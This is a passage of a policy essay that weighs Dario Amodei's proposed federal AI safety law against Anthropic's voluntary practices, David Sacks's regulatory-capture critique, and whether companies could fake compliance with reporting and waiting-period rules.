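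On 30 November, Amodei proposed a five-part outline for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and InfoCom describe what each part would require, and InfoCom also reports what Anthropic says it is already doing.

| Proposed rule | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|
| Companies assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, as well as before release | It has begun to assess the risks of internal training and use |
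| Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block unsafe ones | It can't give itself an equivalent of the power to block |
| Outside evaluators work inside companies with access like an employee's | It has begun working with such evaluators |
| Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successors | It plans to try a 14-day wait |
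| Safeguards keep pace with capabilities, or the government can stop training or deployment | It delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks |

The waiting period is the clearest measure of how much the race matters to Anthropic. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days may be appropriate, but the company plans to wait only 14 days if it acts alone. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly indicates how much extra delay it would accept only if its rivals had to accept it too. Part of the difference may have other causes, since a first trial of any new practice is likely to be cautious.

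Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Critics on the left consider his plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But the politics may soon change. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) points out that the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They could pass a bill, though the president might oppose it.

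### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks the leading companies are using safety to gain an advantage over competitors, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules meant for the public to its own benefit. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his September reply to Amodei and Altman. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that they could slow down whenever they liked. He said they already had a good reason to, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could cost them enormous sums in court. If they insisted on a new law first, he would take it as proof that they wanted to hold back smaller rivals.

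Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) also argues that audits favor big companies because their cost is largely fixed. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% at one that earns $50 million. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does. The column also objects that METR, which Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator, belongs to a network of safety groups funded by Anthropic's investors. That is a reason to scrutinize Anthropic's choice of evaluators, but a law could have the government choose the evaluators instead.

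The economic argument is right about costs, but lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting smaller firms. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic says in its policy that regulators should try to spare small developers unnecessary work. The large companies just behind the leaders would then have the most to fear. A waiting period before a new model can help build the next one might even help these companies catch up, because it would slow the leaders first. Regulatory capture is a more plausible worry for a licensing system with expensive paperwork than for a waiting period that applies to the strongest models.

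Amodei's November proposals would also keep existing liability in full, contrary to the charge that he wants regulation to replace it. A company that obeyed every new rule would still have to pay for harm caused by its negligence. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself from lawsuits and competitors would be unlikely to ask for these terms, although Anthropic would still gain if the rules burdened other companies more.

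Sacks's position is hard to reconcile with what he said three months earlier. In June, Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported his warning that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". By that reasoning, a month's delay should be as dangerous when OpenAI and Anthropic choose it as when a regulator causes it. He has a point that the two leaders could do more by themselves than they sometimes imply, and their delays this autumn support this. But his liability argument works only for harm that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. It also depends on no third developer being close enough to take advantage of a pause.

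### Practice or paperwork

Outside pressure produced both real and false compliance in Bangladeshi clothing factories. More safety committees assessed risks, but some files recorded assessments that the committees had not done. AI companies have better-educated staff and more complicated records, which could make false compliance rarer or harder to detect.

Rules that require a document are the easiest to satisfy without changing any practices. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. He also says that the outside evaluators now working in companies have less access than the companies promised, because full access would expose trade secrets. Karnofsky warns that even at willing companies, staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may focus on meeting its exact wording and forget its purpose.

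But writing reports can also change what a company does. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a long report explaining to its board and the public why its safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky recalls that writing it brought together information from across the company and revealed where the defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed relaxing a filter, colleagues pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. The report made a difference because people expected someone to read it and notice such changes.

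Compliance with rules about dates and access is harder to fake. A company can describe a hurried test as thorough, but if the law bars a model from helping build its successor for 60 days, computer records will show when that work began. The company could still let the 60 days pass without testing much, but it would have no reason to rush the tests, because finishing them early would not get the next model built sooner.

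Regulators could require each developer to file the dates of first internal access, completed pre-launch tests and final approval, along with the launch date managers had originally planned. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish these dates. The dates wouldn't reveal how a model works or how a company protects it. After a few years, they would show how often companies that are running late still finish their tests.
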